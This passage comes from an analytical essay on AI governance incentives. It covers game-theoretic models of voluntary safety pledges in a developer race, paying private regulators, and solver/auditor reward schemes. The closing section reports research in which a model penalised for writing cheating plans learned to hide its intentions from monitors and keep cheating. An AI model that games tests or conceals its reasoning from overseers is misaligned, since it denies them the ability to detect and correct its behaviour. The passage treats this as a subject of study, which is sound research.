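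A binding law can also fail to last. Levy (2026) reports in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that Illinois is one of several states that went ahead with regulating AI despite Trump's warnings, and a federal statute could override their laws. However, the Illinois House passed the bill unanimously, and OpenAI endorsed it. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* adds that, on the day of the House vote, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit the laws of all three states. Companies that have spent money on complying have less reason to want the law repealed, just as Chile's new shareholders had a reason to want its electricity rules to survive.

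### When voluntary promises help in a race

Some early theory suggests that voluntary promises between competing developers can work, provided that a developer loses something by breaking them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses an evolutionary model, in which companies copy what has worked for others instead of calculating the best plan. Two developers race for a prize. A developer that skips safety work moves faster, but if it wins, it may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

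In the version below, which omits minor costs, an unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. A developer that wins alone at the safe speed gets a prize worth 100 per unit of time.

| Chance of disaster for an unsafe winner | Each gets if both are safe | Each gets if both are unsafe | An unsafe developer gets against a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 |
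| 80% | 50 | 15 | 30 |

When the risk is 60%, both would be better off safe. But either could then gain by cutting corners, since 60 is more than 50 and the safe rival would get almost nothing. With an unsafe speed of s, the developers are jointly better off safe if the chance of disaster is above

1 − 1/s,

which is 33% here. They learn to be safe without any rule only if it is above

1 − 1/(3s),

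or 78%. Between the two, they need some outside help.

A sanction on all unsafe development would discourage developers from cutting corners, but it would also punish them when the risk is only 20% and both would gain from moving fast. The regulator may not know the risk. Han and colleagues therefore let each developer choose whether to commit to safety, and the agreement holds only if both sign. If a developer signs and then cuts corners, its rival or an outside institution slows it down as punishment. A developer that refuses to sign faces no sanction.

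When the risk is 60%, a developer does worse by refusing to sign, because developers that were willing to sign will also cut corners when competing with one that won't. The developer that refuses gets 30 instead of 60, less than the 50 it would have got by signing and complying. When the risk is 20%, both can refuse and get 60. Developers therefore sign when the risk is high and refuse when it is low, even though the regulator doesn't know how dangerous the technology is.

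The punishment has to be strong enough to deter cheating. At a risk of 60%, a developer with an honest partner gets 50 if it keeps its word and 60 if it signs and then cheats. If the sanction cuts the cheater's speed from 1.5 to 1.3, it gets 52, which is still more than it would get by keeping its word. If the sanction cuts its speed to 1.2, it gets only 48. Han and colleagues find that when punishment is inefficient, some companies commit and then cheat.

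The White House accord has the voluntary promise but not the sanction for breaking it, so the model gives little reason to expect it to restrain a company that is tempted to cheat. Anthropic's revised policy looks like the strategy that succeeds in the model, being safe only if competitors are. But in the model, everyone knows this condition from the start, and rivals can sign an agreement. Without such an agreement, a company that relaxes its own rules is just joining the race.

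The model also has a large gap, because a disaster in it wipes out the risk-taker's winnings but harms no one else. So when "both unsafe" is the best outcome, "best" means best for the developers. If a disaster could seriously harm the public, the regulator would want safety even when disaster was much less likely, and it couldn't leave companies free to stay out.

### Paying private regulators

Governments may lack the expertise to check advanced models themselves, so one proposal is to license private regulators and require every developer to hire one. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, ask how the government should pay these regulators. A thorough regulator spends 1 more per developer than a cheap one and catches 60% of unsafe developers, while the cheap one catches none. Developers can see which kind they have, and in the cases that matter most, they act safely only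 under a thorough one.

Paying regulators a bounty for each lapse they catch fails to reward deterrence, although it seems efficient because the government pays only for results. A thorough regulator makes its developers behave, so it finds no lapses and earns nothing. Successful deterrence therefore still removes the reason to inspect. The government can instead pay every regulator in advance and take the money back from any that misses a lapse it should have caught. With a payment of 1.2, the regulators' net gains are as follows.

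| | Bounty for each lapse caught | Paid in advance, reclaimed after a missed lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough regulator, developers behave | −1 | 0.2 |
| Cheap regulator, developers cut corners | 0 | 0 |

Regulators do better by being cheap under the bounty but by being thorough under advance payment. In general, thoroughness is the better choice only if the advance payment exceeds the extra cost of being thorough divided by 1 − p², where p is the share of lapses that a cheap regulator catches.

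Bounties have the advantage over advance payment if developers cut corners whoever is watching, because a thorough regulator then has plenty to find. With a payment of 2, it would make 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 from bounties. If paid in advance, it would lose 0.28, because it keeps the payment only if it catches both developers in a race, which happens 36% of the time. Bova and colleagues accept that bounties can appeal in the short run, when unsafe behaviour is rampant. But bounties work against the long-run aim of deterring lapses, not just catching them, and may also tempt regulators to invent or exaggerate lapses.

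Advance payment works only if the government can discover which lapses a private regulator missed. That takes some of the expertise that governments lacked, which is what made private regulators attractive. The government must also commit to keep paying. In a year when every developer behaves safely, it pays for regulators that have caught nobody, and a finance ministry looking for savings would have a reason to cut the payments. Bova and colleagues treat the payment as fixed, so their model doesn't cover how a government would resist cutting it.

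Paying private regulators more isn't always better, because a high payment leads them to keep slowing down developers whose risks are too low to justify the delay. Direct government regulation causes more of this needless delay in the model. It removes all the unsafe behaviour that needed deterring but still slows down low-risk projects, whereas private regulators lose interest in cases where they can't earn the payment. As in the model of the race, this conclusion depends on how much harm falls on outsiders. Bova and colleagues find that over-regulation matters much less when that harm is large.

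### Overseeing the models themselves

Developers face a similar problem when they train one AI model to check another. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model a "solver" that answers questions and an "auditor" that decides whether to have each answer checked. The solver gains Ω from a persuasive wrong answer and loses D if an audit exposes it. The auditor gains G from catching a bad answer, pays A for each audit and loses F for a false alarm. The two are in balance when

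share of good answers = (G − A)/(G + F) and share of answers audited = Ω/D.

A heavier penalty D reduces auditing but leaves the share of good answers unchanged, as in the earlier inspection game, so training rewards can lead to the same problem.

Agarwal and colleagues address this by continually adjusting the rewards. A separate program monitors the solver and the auditor and changes their rewards to keep the solver accurate without constant audits. In tests on programming problems with a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the method reduced false answers by as much as 52%. Continually adjusting rewards is the opposite of commitment, and it can work because models in training adapt gradually to the rewards they have received. A company would try to predict the next change and act on it now. The result therefore doesn't support giving regulators full discretion, and it may not apply to models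 that can predict how their trainers will respond.

OpenAI's stated practice is to keep the graders that score a model during training from seeing its written reasoning. A model that plans to cheat on a test will sometimes write the plan down, which is useful to whoever monitors it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., OpenAI, 2025) reports that a model penalised for writing such plans could learn to hide its intentions and go on cheating. OpenAI's practice is in effect a promise not to use information, and like other ways of benefiting from knowing less, it is hardest to keep when the information is most alarming. Unlike a firm's response to a regulator, the model's behaviour doesn't depend on believing the promise, only on whether the graders actually penalise its reasoning. Regulators and the public do have to believe the promise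 if they are going to rely on that reasoning as evidence, and at present they mostly have to take OpenAI's word for it.
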